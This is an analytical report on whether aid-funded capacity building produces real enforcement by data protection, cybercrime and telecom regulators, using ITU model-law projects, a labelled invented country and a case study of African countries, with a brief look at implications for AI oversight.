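# Does capacity building produce enforcement? The record in data protection, cybersecurity and telecom regulation, and what it predicts for AI oversight

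## What capacity building and enforcement mean

Capacity building is outside help meant to enable an institution to do its job. Aid agencies began giving it to governments in the 1950s and 1960s, largely as education, training and scholarships for officials. Around the turn of the century they extended it to newer bodies: the regulators that license telephone companies, the authorities that protect personal data, and the police units that investigate computer crime. There are now proposals to do the same for AI evaluation and oversight, which means testing AI systems for dangerous or unlawful behaviour and supervising those who build and deploy them.

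Most capacity-building help goes to low-capacity states, meaning states whose agencies lack the staff, money or authority to carry out much of what their laws require. Programme designers usually hope this help will eventually lead to enforcement. Enforcement here means that a regulator applies a binding order or penalty to a party that broke a rule. It excludes passing laws, registering firms and running awareness campaigns, though these may all be worth doing.

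*The Challenge of Capacity Development* (OECD, 2006) reports that about a quarter of donor aid, more than $15 billion a year, went into technical co-operation, most of it with the stated aim of developing capacity. The report avoids the word "building" because it suggests putting up a structure on bare ground from a ready-made plan, which it says is not how capacity grows. It also distinguishes the individual official from the organisation, and both from the surrounding rules and power structures, which determine what an official gains or loses by doing the job. A course for inspectors changes what individuals know, but they may not use that knowledge if a minister can transfer any inspector who annoys the state telephone company.

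A country with a good statute may still lack the capacity to enforce it. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) describe signs of low capacity such as officials who do not turn up for work and wide gaps between law and practice in business regulation. They expect a country like Liberia to need many decades to reach even India's moderate level of capacity. Among African countries that INTERPOL surveyed on cybercrime, only 30% had a system for reporting incidents and 29% had a repository for digital evidence (Infosecurity Magazine, *Interpol Warns of Rapid Rise in Cybercrime on African Continent*). In the same survey, 90% said their law enforcement or prosecution needed significant improvement (INTERPOL, 2025).

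### The forms the help takes

Capacity building comes as model laws, training, advisers, equipment and peer networks, and most programmes mix several of these.

A model law is a template that a country adapts into its own bill. The HIPCAR project produced a set of them for fifteen Caribbean countries. According to ITU's *The HIPCAR project*, expert teams compared the countries' laws with international practice in 2009 and 2010 and drafted model texts in nine areas, including data protection, cybercrime and telecom licensing. Five regional workshops then reviewed and adopted the drafts.

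Training can be a single course or a permanent part of a police academy's teaching. In 2025 the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, developed a programme to teach Kosovo's police what the first officers to reach a cybercrime should do. It also certified local trainers to repeat such courses, the Council of Europe (2026) reports.

Advisers work inside an agency, sometimes for years. DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, supported the Rwanda Revenue Authority for eleven years. In that time the number of outside advisers fell from about ten to two and tax collection rose sixfold, according to DFID's *How to note capacity development*. The programme also paid for a new head office and computer systems and helped write the authority's founding laws, so the rise cannot be credited to the advisers alone. The same note calls the general evidence on capacity development fragmented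 and patchy.

In a land project in Malawi, the World Bank supplied office equipment and staff training, and 32 land registries were running on computers by the project's close. Together with simpler procedures, this cut the time for a property transfer from nine months to four. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Elements That Enhance Institutional Capacity Development in World Bank Projects* (2023) notes that the momentum was then hard to sustain because land reform appeared in neither the government's next growth strategy nor the Bank's.

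Peer networks connect officials who do the same job in different countries. Under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, each member state keeps a contact point that foreign investigators can reach at any hour, for example to ask for data to be preserved before a company deletes it.

### Who pays and who delivers

The money and the expertise often come from different organizations. Between 2008 and 2013 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, and the European Commission ran three projects that drafted regional model laws and helped governments turn them into bills: HIPCAR in the Caribbean, HIPSSA in sub-Saharan Africa and ICB4PAC in the Pacific. The Commission contributed €8 million and ITU half a million dollars. HIPCAR's share was $3 million, 95% of it from the Commission. That was about $200,000 for each country, spread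 over nine areas of law.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime projects help states align their laws with the Budapest Convention and train police, prosecutors and judges to use them. They include a worldwide series that began as GLACY in 2013 and continues as GLACY-e. An office in Bucharest runs the projects. At the end of 2025 it had 47 staff and seven projects with combined budgets of about €40.8 million, and the EU was again the main donor. Such funding can stop at short notice. The United States paused its contribution from January to March 2025, and according to the office's report for 2025, one project, Octopus, has no secure funding beyond 2026.

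World Bank telecom projects helped governments set up and train regulators as they opened state monopolies to competition. The Bank lends to governments on a much larger scale and usually includes capacity building in projects with another main purpose. In its review of work in sub-Saharan Africa, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group estimated that 72% of projects had at least one capacity-building objective, while fewer than one in six made it the primary focus.

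### What the agencies do all week

The number of telecom regulators worldwide grew from 13 in 1990 to 132 by mid-2004, according to ITU's *Report on domestic enforcement of telecommunication laws* (2006). Their staff check whether licence applicants have the money and engineers to run a network, review the prices that operators file, assign radio frequencies and answer consumers' complaints. They also settle disputes over interconnection, the terms on which one company must carry another's calls. The Digital Regulation Handbook's *Regulatory governance and independence* (2020) calls licensing the cornerstone of the job.

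Enforcement in telecoms might mean ordering a company to connect a rival's network by a certain date, fining it for poor service, or sending inspectors to seal an unlicensed transmitter. The body that holds these powers varies by country. Uganda's regulator could impose some fines itself but needed the public prosecutor's authority to bring criminal cases, which it obtained. In Colombia, when ITU compiled its report, a government agency other than the regulator did all the enforcing.

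A data protection authority supervises how organisations use personal data. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) publishes enough to show what it routinely does. Gichana (2025), in *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy*, counts 7,223 registered data handlers, eight guidance notes and 192 advisories in the office's first five years. ODPC's *eBulletin 17th Edition* (2025) reports a two-day awareness session and a colloquium with judges, and its *Data Bulletin* (2026) reports a meeting with the network providers' association. Complaints arrive daily, and the law allows 90 days to deal with each.

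Little of that is enforcement. The office enforces when it orders an organisation to put a breach right (an enforcement notice), fines it (a penalty notice), or orders compensation for the person harmed. It also issues determinations, which are formal rulings on complaints, but these count as enforcement only if they go against the organisation.

Officers in a police force's cybercrime unit take reports from victims, trace payments, copy the contents of seized phones in a way that a court will accept, request records from companies and foreign police, and hand files to prosecutors. Enforcement here means a prosecution that ends in a conviction, so it depends on prosecutors and judges as much as on the unit. Arrests come earlier and draw more attention. INTERPOL (2026) credits four operations it coordinated in Africa with more than 1,500 arrests and the recovery of over $100 million, and counts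 17 countries that enacted or amended cybercrime laws in 2025, but gives no number of convictions alongside these figures.

### The enforcement ladder

A country can get stuck anywhere between a draft bill and a working regulator, and knowing only whether it has a data protection law doesn't show where. The enforcement ladder has six steps, and a country's score is the highest step it has reached.

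1. Law passed: parliament has adopted the statute.
2. Law in force: the statute now binds people. Some statutes wait years for a minister to name the starting date.
3. Authority appointed and staffed: someone holds the post and has people to do the work.
4. First binding sanction or order against a party that broke the rule. For a cybercrime law, this is the first conviction.
5. Sanction paid or obeyed.
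6. Repeated sanctions that also reach a powerful firm or state body.

Tavara is an invented country with two million people and a state-owned phone company. In 2010 its officials attend the regional workshops and approve a model data protection law. In 2012 the ministry asks for in-country assistance, which is help for one government in turning the regional model into its own bill. The project uses the method that *HIPCAR* (Bazzanella, 2013) set out for the Caribbean. A local lawyer and an international expert compare Tavara's existing law with the model, a national team writes the draft with their support, and ministries, police, companies and consumer groups review it at a validation workshop. Forty officials take a course on it. When the funding ends in September 2013, the project has delivered everything it promised and its managers record 100% completion, but Tavara has no data protection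 law and is still below the first step.

ITU's *Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* (2013) scored in-country help under the African project at 98% overall, and at 100% for data protection help in six countries. Its scale ran from planned through ongoing and validated to adopted, with no level for an authority operating or issuing an order. ITU was open about this limit. Bazzanella, who managed the three projects, described a four-stage cycle in which they covered only regional models and national implementation, leaving monitoring and review for later. Completion scores are a fair way to judge a drafting project, but they are not evidence about regulation.

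Suppose Tavara holds an election in 2014 and the new cabinet ignores the bill until 2018. (Bazzanella lists changes of government among the projects' difficulties, along with late requests for help and a shortage of local skills.) Parliament passes the bill that year, which is step one. The minister signs the commencement order in 2020, which is step two. A commissioner takes office in 2021 but has no investigators, and the country reaches step three only in 2023, when the budget pays for six staff. In 2024 the commissioner orders a private clinic to stop publishing patients' names. The clinic obeys within a month, so steps four and five come almost together. The next year the commissioner fines the state phone company for selling customer records, but a court suspends the fine, and Tavara stays on step five.

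Regulators reported problems to the ITU for its 2006 study that included courts suspending their decisions indefinitely through preliminary injunctions, and operators resisting a new agency's inspections and orders.

### Why fines alone are a poor measure

Fines are the easiest sanctions to count because regulators and newspapers publicise them, but counting only fines can badly understate enforcement. ODPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) lists 247 determinations, 112 enforcement notices and 19 penalty notices up to the end of May 2025. Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026) puts the totals at 357, 134 and 20 by January 2026, along with 184 compensation orders. In those eight months or so, the office ruled on 110 more complaints and issued 22 more enforcement notices but only one more penalty notice, so a count of penalty notices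 alone could suggest that it had almost stopped work. The count should also include successful prosecutions and settlements whose terms the regulator can enforce.

Payment also has its own step on the ladder because an appeal or injunction can delay a fine for years after it is announced, and a small agency may have no means of collecting it.

Low case numbers are the hardest to interpret, because a regulator may have few cases either when companies obey or when nobody is looking. The economics of law enforcement, on which ITU drew in 2006, explains how both can happen. A firm compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Kenya's Act allows fines of up to 5 million shillings. A company that puts its chance of such a fine at one in a hundred faces an expected cost of 50,000 shillings, and has reason to break the rule whenever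 that would earn it more. If the chance is one in two, the expected cost is 2.5 million, so far fewer firms offend and the regulator has few cases even though it is looking. For the expected fine to equal the harm, the fine must equal the harm divided by the probability. At one in a hundred, a breach that does 1 million shillings of damage would need a fine of 100 million, twenty times the Kenyan maximum.

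Complaints and inspections help distinguish a compliant market from an inactive regulator. ODPC had resolved 7,497 of its 7,611 complaints by May 2025, about thirty for every determination it issued. That ratio would fit equally well with an office that settles most disputes by agreement or one that closes files quickly. Distinguishing the two requires looking at individual cases to see who the complaint was against, what the office ordered, and whether anyone complied.

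## Four views of what capacity building achieves

People who run, evaluate or study capacity building mostly agree that passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Yellow Card, a stablecoin company, counted 45 African countries with data protection laws and 39 fully operational authorities, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). Neither figure shows how many of the 39 have punished anyone.

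The four views differ on what happens after a law passes, and why. Programme offices mostly expect enforcement to follow with time. Some development researchers argue that aid rewards governments for appearing to reform. Economists who study regulators blame weak enforcement on politics and money, and digital rights groups worry about how governments use their new powers.

### Enforcement follows after a delay

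The case for patience starts from the enforcement ladder, where each step depends on the one before. Elections and budget rounds can slow every step, as they did in the invented country of Tavara, and new regulators often give companies a grace period before punishing anyone. So at any moment many countries will have a law but no cases, and their lack of cases is weak evidence about where they will end up.

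The argument also needs continuing pressure on a country to progress once the law exists. Trade could provide it. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) attributes the copying of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly to African policymakers' fear that doing nothing would deter digital trade and foreign investors. That fear better explains why a parliament passes a law than why an authority uses it. Public complaints are probably the stronger pressure, because they keep coming whether or not the government is interested.

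The Council of Europe's cybercrime office works in this order. It first helps a state reform its legislation, then gives it priority for training and other non-legislative help once it has joined the Budapest Convention or been invited to join. By the Council of Europe's count, 70 states had cybercrime laws in line with the convention in 2013 and 134 had them by December 2025. If enforcement does follow with a delay, new convictions should appear over the coming years in the 64 states added since 2013.

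Some observers think the delay is already ending in data protection. *The Year of the Teeth* (2025), a yearly review by the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory, describes the past decade in Africa as one of adopting laws and 2025 as the year those laws "grew teeth", with regulators deciding disputes, imposing fines and securing convictions. The firm's *Nigeria*, a retrospective on 2025, describes assertive enforcement replacing grace periods in the country.

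If many old laws had never produced a case, that would count heavily against this view. Lesotho passed its Data Protection Act in 2011, and the government had still not appointed the commission in March 2026, according to Cenfri. But one such country is weak evidence. If every country with a data protection law had a 10% chance each year of reaching its first sanction, 41% would have reached it after five years and 79% after fifteen, leaving about one in five still waiting by chance alone. If half of all fifteen-year-old laws had produced no sanction, however, then either the yearly chance is much lower than 10% or some of these countries are not moving toward enforcement at all.

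Critics can fairly complain that "not yet" excuses any failure. The best reply is to accept a deadline, such as enforcement in four in five countries by the fifteenth year, and to count older and newer laws separately. Cenfri dates the turn towards the GDPR model in Africa to 2016, so much of the legislation there is still young, and a count that mixes old and new laws will make the record look worse than it is.

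The delay argument has another weakness that a deadline does not remove. It concerns the order in which institutions develop, so it would apply equally to a country that never received help. If unassisted countries reach their first sanction just as quickly, the programmes have supplied at most a draft.

### Programmes that reward the look of reform

A much less patient view is that many laws produce no cases because everyone involved has already got what they wanted from them. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, argue that many reforms fail because governments adopt the outward form of a working institution, such as a law or an agency, without its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry, a term they take from the sociology of organisations.

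Pritchett and colleagues argue that a public body can earn the support it needs to survive either by showing results or by pointing out that it resembles a body that works well in another country. Results are slow, risky and hard to measure, while resemblance is quick. Where nobody checks results, a sensible manager chooses resemblance, and the staff learn to follow procedure and avoid initiative.

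Donors unintentionally reinforce this choice. They find it easiest to report money spent, training sessions held and reforms adopted, which look good at the end of the year but can happen without any change in how an agency performs. Tavara's project managers had their 100% score, the ministry had a modern bill to show visitors, the consultants had completed their contracts, and none of them stood to lose anything if the bill went no further.

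The second part of the argument concerns countries that do set up the agency. *Capability Traps?*, by Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, describes "premature load bearing", in which governments and donors ask a new body to do the whole job of a mature one at once, and the strain can weaken or even destroy the ability it had. Tavara's commissioner has six investigators. If 600 complaints arrive in a year, each investigator must close one every two and a half working days, with no time left to inspect a ministry or take a phone company to court. Investigators are likely to close files quickly, and companies are likely to learn that they can ignore the law.

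When the agency then disappoints, its backers often choose capacity building as the remedy. Pritchett and colleagues explain that lack of training is always a plausible diagnosis, because there is always something the staff do not know. Training raises what the agency could achieve if everyone worked to the best of their ability, but it does much less for an agency already overwhelmed by its workload. Donors may also protect their own project by running it through a separate unit, which can produce a string of successful projects in a sector that never improves. Either way, the failure leads to another round of the same help, and this can go on for decades.

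Three of their examples come from outside technology regulation. In 1996 researchers found 48% of teachers absent from government schools in rural parts of several Indian states. A national programme then paid for buildings, hiring and teacher training. When researchers returned in 2008, they found more pupils and better buildings, but the preliminary absence rate was again 48%. Mozambique revised its budget laws and installed a modern payments system, and assessors gave it an average of B for its written rules and C for what officials do. In Solomon Islands a foreign mission paid for a new courthouse that judges used twice in its first year, despite a growing backlog of 800 cases. The researchers who cite these cases chose them because they knew them well, so the examples show that mimicry happens but not how common it is.

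They also estimate how slowly states have improved. They put government effectiveness on a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), on which Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008. If Myanmar began at 1 at independence in 1948, it gained 1.5 points in sixty years, or 0.025 a year, and at that pace would need another 300 years to reach 10. Across three such measures, the fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average. These numbers illustrate slow progress but are a poor forecast, because a country's pace can change. They also describe whole governments, and a single agency can do much better than the state around it, as Rwanda's tax authority did.

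This view would be harder to defend if agencies that began with a borrowed law went on to sanction ministries and large firms, especially within a few years and in several countries. Its strongest opponents would add that nearly every working regulator has copied something. A statute that nobody uses today may still be a starting point for enforcement, because a future judge, journalist or commissioner can draw on it.

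Pritchett and colleagues can answer that they do not object to all copying. They want every country to have effective vaccines and accept that there are only a few known ways to stop hyperinflation. They object to copying where the work consists of many separate judgements that officials make face to face with people who want different things. By that test, a country can easily copy a model law but will struggle to copy the skill of deciding whether a particular hospital broke it.

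One possible remedy is called Cash on Delivery. A donor and a government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once an independent party has verified the result. A data protection authority, for example, might receive money for every order that an organisation obeys. This would stop rewarding agencies for appearances, but it would also give them a reason to favour orders that are easy to obey.

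### Skill is rarely what is missing

Economists who study telephone, power and water regulation start from the temptation every government faces to hold prices too low for a utility to recover its investment. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, point out that utilities combine three features that rarely occur together: they cannot move their cables or pipes elsewhere, there is room for only a few suppliers, and nearly every voter is a customer. Suppose a phone company has spent $100 million on a network that costs $20 million a year to run, and needs another $12 million a year to recover that investment. If the government forces prices down until revenue is $21 million, the company will keep operating, because closing would leave it with nothing. The government wins votes, but the company stops investing, and other investors who expect the same treatment stay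 away.

A government that wants phone networks built therefore has to restrain itself in a way that investors believe. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller 1994) compares telecom regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and finds that many different regulatory procedures can work as long as something keeps officials from making arbitrary decisions. Spiller and Tommasi conclude that rules on prices and market entry matter only once such restraints are in place. If they are right, a course on calculating fair interconnection charges is of little use to a regulator whose minister can overturn them.

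Levy and Spiller were explaining investment, and they worried mainly about governments that mistreat companies. Their argument applies to enforcement only if a regulator too weak to resist a minister is also too weak to control a company with friends in government.

Laffont (2001), in *Enforcement, Regulation and Development*, argues that good laws are fairly easy to import, since a competent team of lawyers can do it, but much harder to enforce because of corruption, a lack of money and technical resources, and regulators' weak bargaining position. In one of his examples, a regulator in Côte d'Ivoire did not use its contractual penalties. In another, Tanzania's regulator tried to shut down a mobile operator's service in a region the operator's licence did not cover, but after the courts and the president became involved, all mobile licences became national.

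Laffont also models why a government might choose weak enforcement. In a simple example, a company is offered a contract to run a phone network before it knows whether its costs will be low or high, which are equally likely. It would gain $10 million if costs are low and lose $10 million if they are high. This is a fair bet, so the company signs. If its costs turn out to be high, it will try to reopen the contract, and the regulator can hold it to the terms only with some probability, which rises with spending on enforcement.

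The government could avoid the fight by promising that the company will never lose money. But it has to keep the $20 million gap between the two outcomes, because otherwise a low-cost company would pretend to be a high-cost one. With both the promise and the gap, the company would gain $20 million when costs are low and nothing when they are high, an average profit of $10 million at the public's expense. The government can reduce this profit by demanding less efficiency from a high-cost company, but then some efficiency is lost.

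Laffont calculates how much a government should spend on enforcement. The best amount falls as raising taxes becomes more costly to citizens, and it falls further where officials are easier to bribe. In *Regulation and Development*, Laffont reports that raising an extra dollar in tax costs citizens about $1.30 in rich countries, while estimates for Malaysia and the Philippines imply $2.20 and $3.50. A poor country might therefore underenforce knowingly, and a training course would not change the calculation.

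The same model, however, implies that if a donor pays for the auditors and lawyers, enforcement becomes cheaper for the government and should increase, at least until the money runs out. Laffont's argument therefore counts against training alone but is compatible with capacity building that pays salaries and legal bills.

Two studies bear on the claim that political support matters more than rules. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) coded the text of 59 evaluations of projects and country programmes in sub-Saharan Africa. Ratings were clearly higher where evaluators described strong support from organised groups with a stake in the reform, but showed no relationship with positive accounts of changes to laws and policies. IEG cautions that policy reform was also the topic its sources mentioned least. Also, an evaluator who was pleased with a project probably both rated it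 highly and praised its local support. Trillas and Montoya, in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, studied telecom regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries. They found that measuring legal independence alone gives a partly distorted picture, and that independence in both law and practice was associated with wider phone coverage.

Levy and Spiller found that regulators could become credible even in unpromising conditions, though this sometimes required very rigid rules. In *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, Spiller describes how Jamaica wrote the terms of phone regulation into a detailed licence, so that contract law protected those terms if the government changed its mind. He also warns that an independent agency with a vague mandate protects investors very little. Programme designers should therefore put safeguards in place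 before they fund training, and a narrow power that a regulator must use may be more useful than a broad one that it may use.

Evidence that regulators began to issue sanctions after a training programme, while their budget, independence and political backing stayed the same, would refute this view. The most serious objection, which comes partly from the view's own supporters, is that independence and funding do not by themselves give an agency the skills it needs. Laffont lists missing training programmes among the reasons why developing countries cannot audit companies' costs. Police officers, however independent, must learn how to copy a phone so that the evidence holds up in court. Cenfri notes that South Africa's Information Regulator, among the best-funded data protection authorities on the continent, says it cannot keep skilled staff.

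The reply is that South Africa's problem is keeping staff, which depends largely on pay and prospects. If a regulator trains ten investigators and loses eight to banks and law firms, it has a shortage of skill that another course would not fix. Laffont's own list includes the difficulty of paying auditors well alongside the lack of training. This argument is strong for ordinary regulatory work but weaker for tasks that nobody in the country has yet learned to do, where a first course might matter a great deal.

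### Enforcement that serves other ends

Digital rights groups do not assume, as the three arguments above do, that more enforcement is good. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Access Now opposed the UN Convention against Cybercrime during its negotiation, arguing that it would give governments broad surveillance powers, with weak safeguards, that they could use against journalists and critics.

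Their reasoning applies to capacity building in general. A new law gives officials powers, and whoever appoints and pays those officials can influence whom they target. Governments care most about cases that protect them from embarrassment or bring in money, so an agency that wants to keep its budget has reason to favour those cases. Help that makes the agency more competent also makes it better at pursuing them. A police unit that has learned to extract messages from a fraudster's phone can do the same with a reporter's. So a country might climb most of the enforcement ladder while its citizens become worse off.

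The Council of Europe takes part of this concern seriously. It supported experts in the UN negotiations to get minimum human rights safeguards into the text. It believes this succeeded, but still describes putting the safeguards into practice as a challenge. Its projects also train defence lawyers and involve civil society groups. Judging whether such measures restrain a government that wants to misuse a law requires evidence about convictions, which the later discussion of cybercrime programmes covers.

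The version of the argument about money does not assume bad intentions. Where an extra dollar of tax costs citizens two or three, a finance ministry has good reason to let a regulator fund itself from registration fees and fines. The regulator will then prefer work that brings in fees. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) reports that Tanzania's authority set an April deadline for registration and Eswatini's a March deadline for organisations to submit maps of the data they hold, with possible sanctions for those that failed to comply. These deadlines are consistent with a preference for fee income, but also with a young authority's need to know whom it supervises before it can inspect anyone.

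The ladder's sixth step is based on the size of an authority's targets. A powerful target is good evidence that the authority isn't merely picking on the weak, but it does not prove good faith. Azurix, a water company, paid almost $440 million in 1999 for a concession in the province of Buenos Aires. Within two years it had decided to hand the concession back and go to international arbitration, accusing the provincial government of breaking written promises on prices and other matters. Spiller and Tommasi treat this as a government taking a company's investment without taking over the company. If Azurix was right, a simple tally of decisions against large firms would have counted the episode as strong regulation.

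Settlements are similarly ambiguous. Launch Base Africa's *Brinkmanship and Secrecy* describes regulators' 2025 disputes with Meta and the delivery company Glovo as ending in hastily negotiated deals. A secret deal may have changed what the company does or only raised money.

Case lists could provide evidence against this view. It is wrong for a country if most cybercrime convictions there concern fraud and hacking, authorities order ministries to change their practices about as often as the complaints against those ministries warrant, and fees roughly cover costs.

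One objection is that every new regulator begins with easy cases, and that small offenders do real harm. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (July & August 2025)* (2025) reports that Uganda's first criminal conviction under its data protection law was of a loan company director, for failing to register and for misusing people's data. The authority would not have protected the company's borrowers any better by waiting to pursue a larger company.

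Defenders of the view can concede this for data protection and still maintain the view for cybercrime, because intimidation does not need many cases. Suppose that a police unit brings 200 prosecutions in a year, 195 for fraud and five against people who criticised a governor. Those five may be enough to silence every newsroom in the province, even though 97.5% of the unit's cases served the law's purpose. Testing the view therefore requires reading each political case, however few there are, and asking whether the programme gave the police the law or the tools they used.

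### Where the four views part

These views can each be right about different countries, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, the delay, mimicry and incentive arguments all predict a country with a law and an authority but no sanctions after four years. The views' predictions differ on four questions.

| View | Do assisted countries climb the ladder? | Is skill or incentive the constraint? | Against whom are the rules used? | Does the record carry over to AI? |
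|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Yes, most of them, given ten to fifteen years | Skill and time | Small offenders first, large ones later | Yes, so expect laws soon and cases much later |
| Mimicry | To step two or three, then they stop | Incentive: donors and governments gain from appearances | Hardly anyone | Yes, and the harder work makes overload worse |
| Institutions and incentives | Only where independence, money and political support allow | Incentive | Firms without political protection | Yes, for any agency that the government can overrule |
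| Other ends | Yes, often | Incentive, on the part of those who control the agency | Critics, small firms and whoever can pay | Yes, including the risk of misuse |

The first question is whether assisted countries climb. The answer depends on steps four to six, because everyone expects help with drafting to produce some laws. It also requires a comparison with countries that had no help. A fair comparison is hard because governments that ask for help may already be keener than others. If so, the assisted group would have done better anyway, and a small advantage would be weak evidence that the help worked. If assisted countries do no better despite that head start, there is good reason to doubt that the programmes work.

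It is harder to tell whether regulators are held back by a lack of skill or a lack of incentive, because training, money and political backing tend to arrive together when a government becomes interested in a subject. The most useful cases are those in which only one of these changed, such as a regulator that received training but no larger budget, or one whose head gained protection from dismissal while the staff stayed the same.

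The third question is who authorities use the rules against. To answer it, a list of targets has to record each target's size, whether it was a private firm, a state body or an individual, what it had done, and whether the order protected anyone. A data protection authority that fines fifty lenders and never a ministry might still be doing valuable work, and it would be at step five.

Whether the record carries over to AI depends partly on how similar AI oversight is to the earlier regulatory work. So far AI seems to be following data protection, with the documents coming first. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) reports a steep rise in AI policies, guidelines and bills across the continent, and WeeTracker counts 16 African countries with national AI strategies.

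The later steps might differ for two reasons, one that would make them easier and one that would make them harder. Testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour may be closer to the vaccine end of the distinction that Pritchett and colleagues draw, because a test result from one country is useful in any other where people use the same model, so a small state would not need to repeat the work. Acting on the result could be harder, because a regulator that struggles to make a domestic phone company pay a fine would have to get a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country to obey an order. On the incentive view, that regulator would have less bargaining power than any of the telecom regulators Laffont described.

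## Twelve countries that got help with data protection laws

It is easiest to check whether assisted countries climb the enforcement ladder when one programme gave several governments the same kind of help at about the same time. The three projects that ITU and the European Commission ran between 2008 and 2013 come close to that. By the time HIPSSA (sub-Saharan Africa), HIPCAR (the Caribbean) and ICB4PAC (the Pacific) closed, twelve governments had received in-country help with a data protection law. Seven are African (Lesotho, Liberia, Namibia, Rwanda, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe) and five are Caribbean (Barbados, Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines).

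Five of the seven African countries now have a data protection law in force, and four have a working authority. Only Tanzania is known to have issued a binding order against someone who broke the law. This section leaves open what the five Caribbean countries did after 2013, so most of what follows concerns Africa.

### From regional study to national bill

ITU reports that African economic organisations and associations of regulators asked for the African project. When it opened in December 2008, ITU put the budget at about $5 million for 43 countries. Split evenly across the countries and the project's eight subjects, that is less than $15,000 per subject per country. The actual split was less even, because only fifteen countries took in-country help, on one to five subjects each, but the sum was still small for changing how a state behaves.

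ITU's *Methodology* describes the steps between the comparison of national laws and the finished model law. For each subject, the project team identified the region's best practices and failures. Officials, regulators, companies and academics then discussed a draft policy, which settled the main choices, and adopted a version that suited the region. After adopting the policy, they worked through a model law that put those choices into legal language. Regional organisations reported on progress at ministers' meetings, so ministers had often heard of the model before a consultant arrived to adapt it.

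In-country help then followed the steps described for Tavara, from a comparison of laws to a validation workshop and training for officials. Each government kept the final say over its draft. Bazzanella, the project manager, defined harmonisation as similar responses to similar problems and different responses to different ones, so each country could depart from the model. None of the steps set a date for a parliamentary vote, a budget for the new authority or a deadline for naming its head.

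The Pacific project stopped short of this. Governments there wanted to prepare for possible harmonisation, so the team wrote reports for each country to consider when drawing up its own rules. South-South Galaxy, a catalogue of development projects, gives a more generous account. According to its *Capacity-building and ICT Policy, Regulatory and Legislative Frameworks Support*, the region adopted harmonised guidelines and the beneficiary countries have since implemented them. In any case, data protection was not among the project's seven priorities, so no Pacific country belongs to the group.

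### What 100% measured

In October 2013 ITU published completion scores for the help given to African and Caribbean countries. *HIPSSA (Sub-Saharan Africa) Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* lists 34 pieces of in-country work, seven of them on data protection. Six of those seven scored 100%, and the work in Liberia scored 75%. *HIPCAR (Caribbean) Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* shows 100% for everything, including the data protection work in five countries.

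ITU does not explain how it turned its four stages, from planned to adopted, into percentages, but every piece of work scored either 75 or 100, which suggests 25 points for each stage. If so, Liberia's draft had been through its validation workshop and was waiting for adoption. A country's overall score is the average of its pieces of work, so Liberia's 85% comes from 100% for two subjects and 75% for three.

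It is less clear what "adopted" meant. In the Caribbean table the last stage is headed "Adopted (Ministers)", so it required only the ministers' approval, and parliament came later, if at all. The African heading, "Adopted (National Transposition)", sounds more like a law, but it cannot have meant an Act of parliament, because Namibia scored 100% and still had no data protection law in 2026. Namibia had only a draft, yet it got the same score as Lesotho, whose law had already been in force for more than a year and a half. The score measured whether the consultants and officials had finished the work they agreed to do.

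ITU says the three projects had an "overwhelmingly positive impact" and attributes this to their method. That description is fair if the aim was to produce drafts that officials would accept.

### Where the countries stood in late 2026

The table shows when each country reached each of the first four steps of the ladder. A question mark means the date is doubtful. "None known" means no published order has been found. A regulator may have issued one without publishing it, which matters most for the three countries at step three.

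| Country | 1. Law passed | 2. In force | 3. Authority at work | 4. First binding order | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Nov 2022 | May 2023 | April 2024 | July 2025 | 4 (payment unknown) |
| Rwanda | Oct 2021 | Oct 2021, with penalties from Oct 2023 | March 2022 | None known | 3 |
| Zambia | March 2021 | April 2021 | By April 2025 (?) | None known | 3 |
| Zimbabwe | 2021 | 2021 (?) | By 2023 (?) | None known | 3 |
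| Lesotho | 2011 or early 2012 (?) | Feb 2012 | Not appointed | None | 2 |
| Namibia | No law | | | | 0 |
| Liberia | No law | | | | 0 |
| Barbados, Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For the Caribbean countries, "unknown" does not mean "no law". Any of them may have reached any step.

### Lesotho has a law and no commission

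Lesotho was the quickest of the seven to legislate and has made the least progress since. Its parliament's *Data Protection Act, 2012* took effect on 22 February 2012, the day the government published it in the official gazette. It is Act 5 of 2012, but other accounts date it to 2011 because its short title is the Data Protection Act, 2011. Its opening words describe it as an Act to establish a Data Protection Commission.

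Fourteen years later the government had still not set the commission up. LENA's *Urgent gaps in cyber security, data protection outlined* reports that in April 2026 the information ministry's chief legal officer, 'Makamohelo Mofilikoane, called this the biggest challenge the country faced in the field. The law requires organisations to report data breaches, but the commission that should receive the reports and follow them up does not exist. Mofilikoane said that many breaches go unreported, that people often never learn their information was exposed, and that those who do may struggle to prove who is liable.

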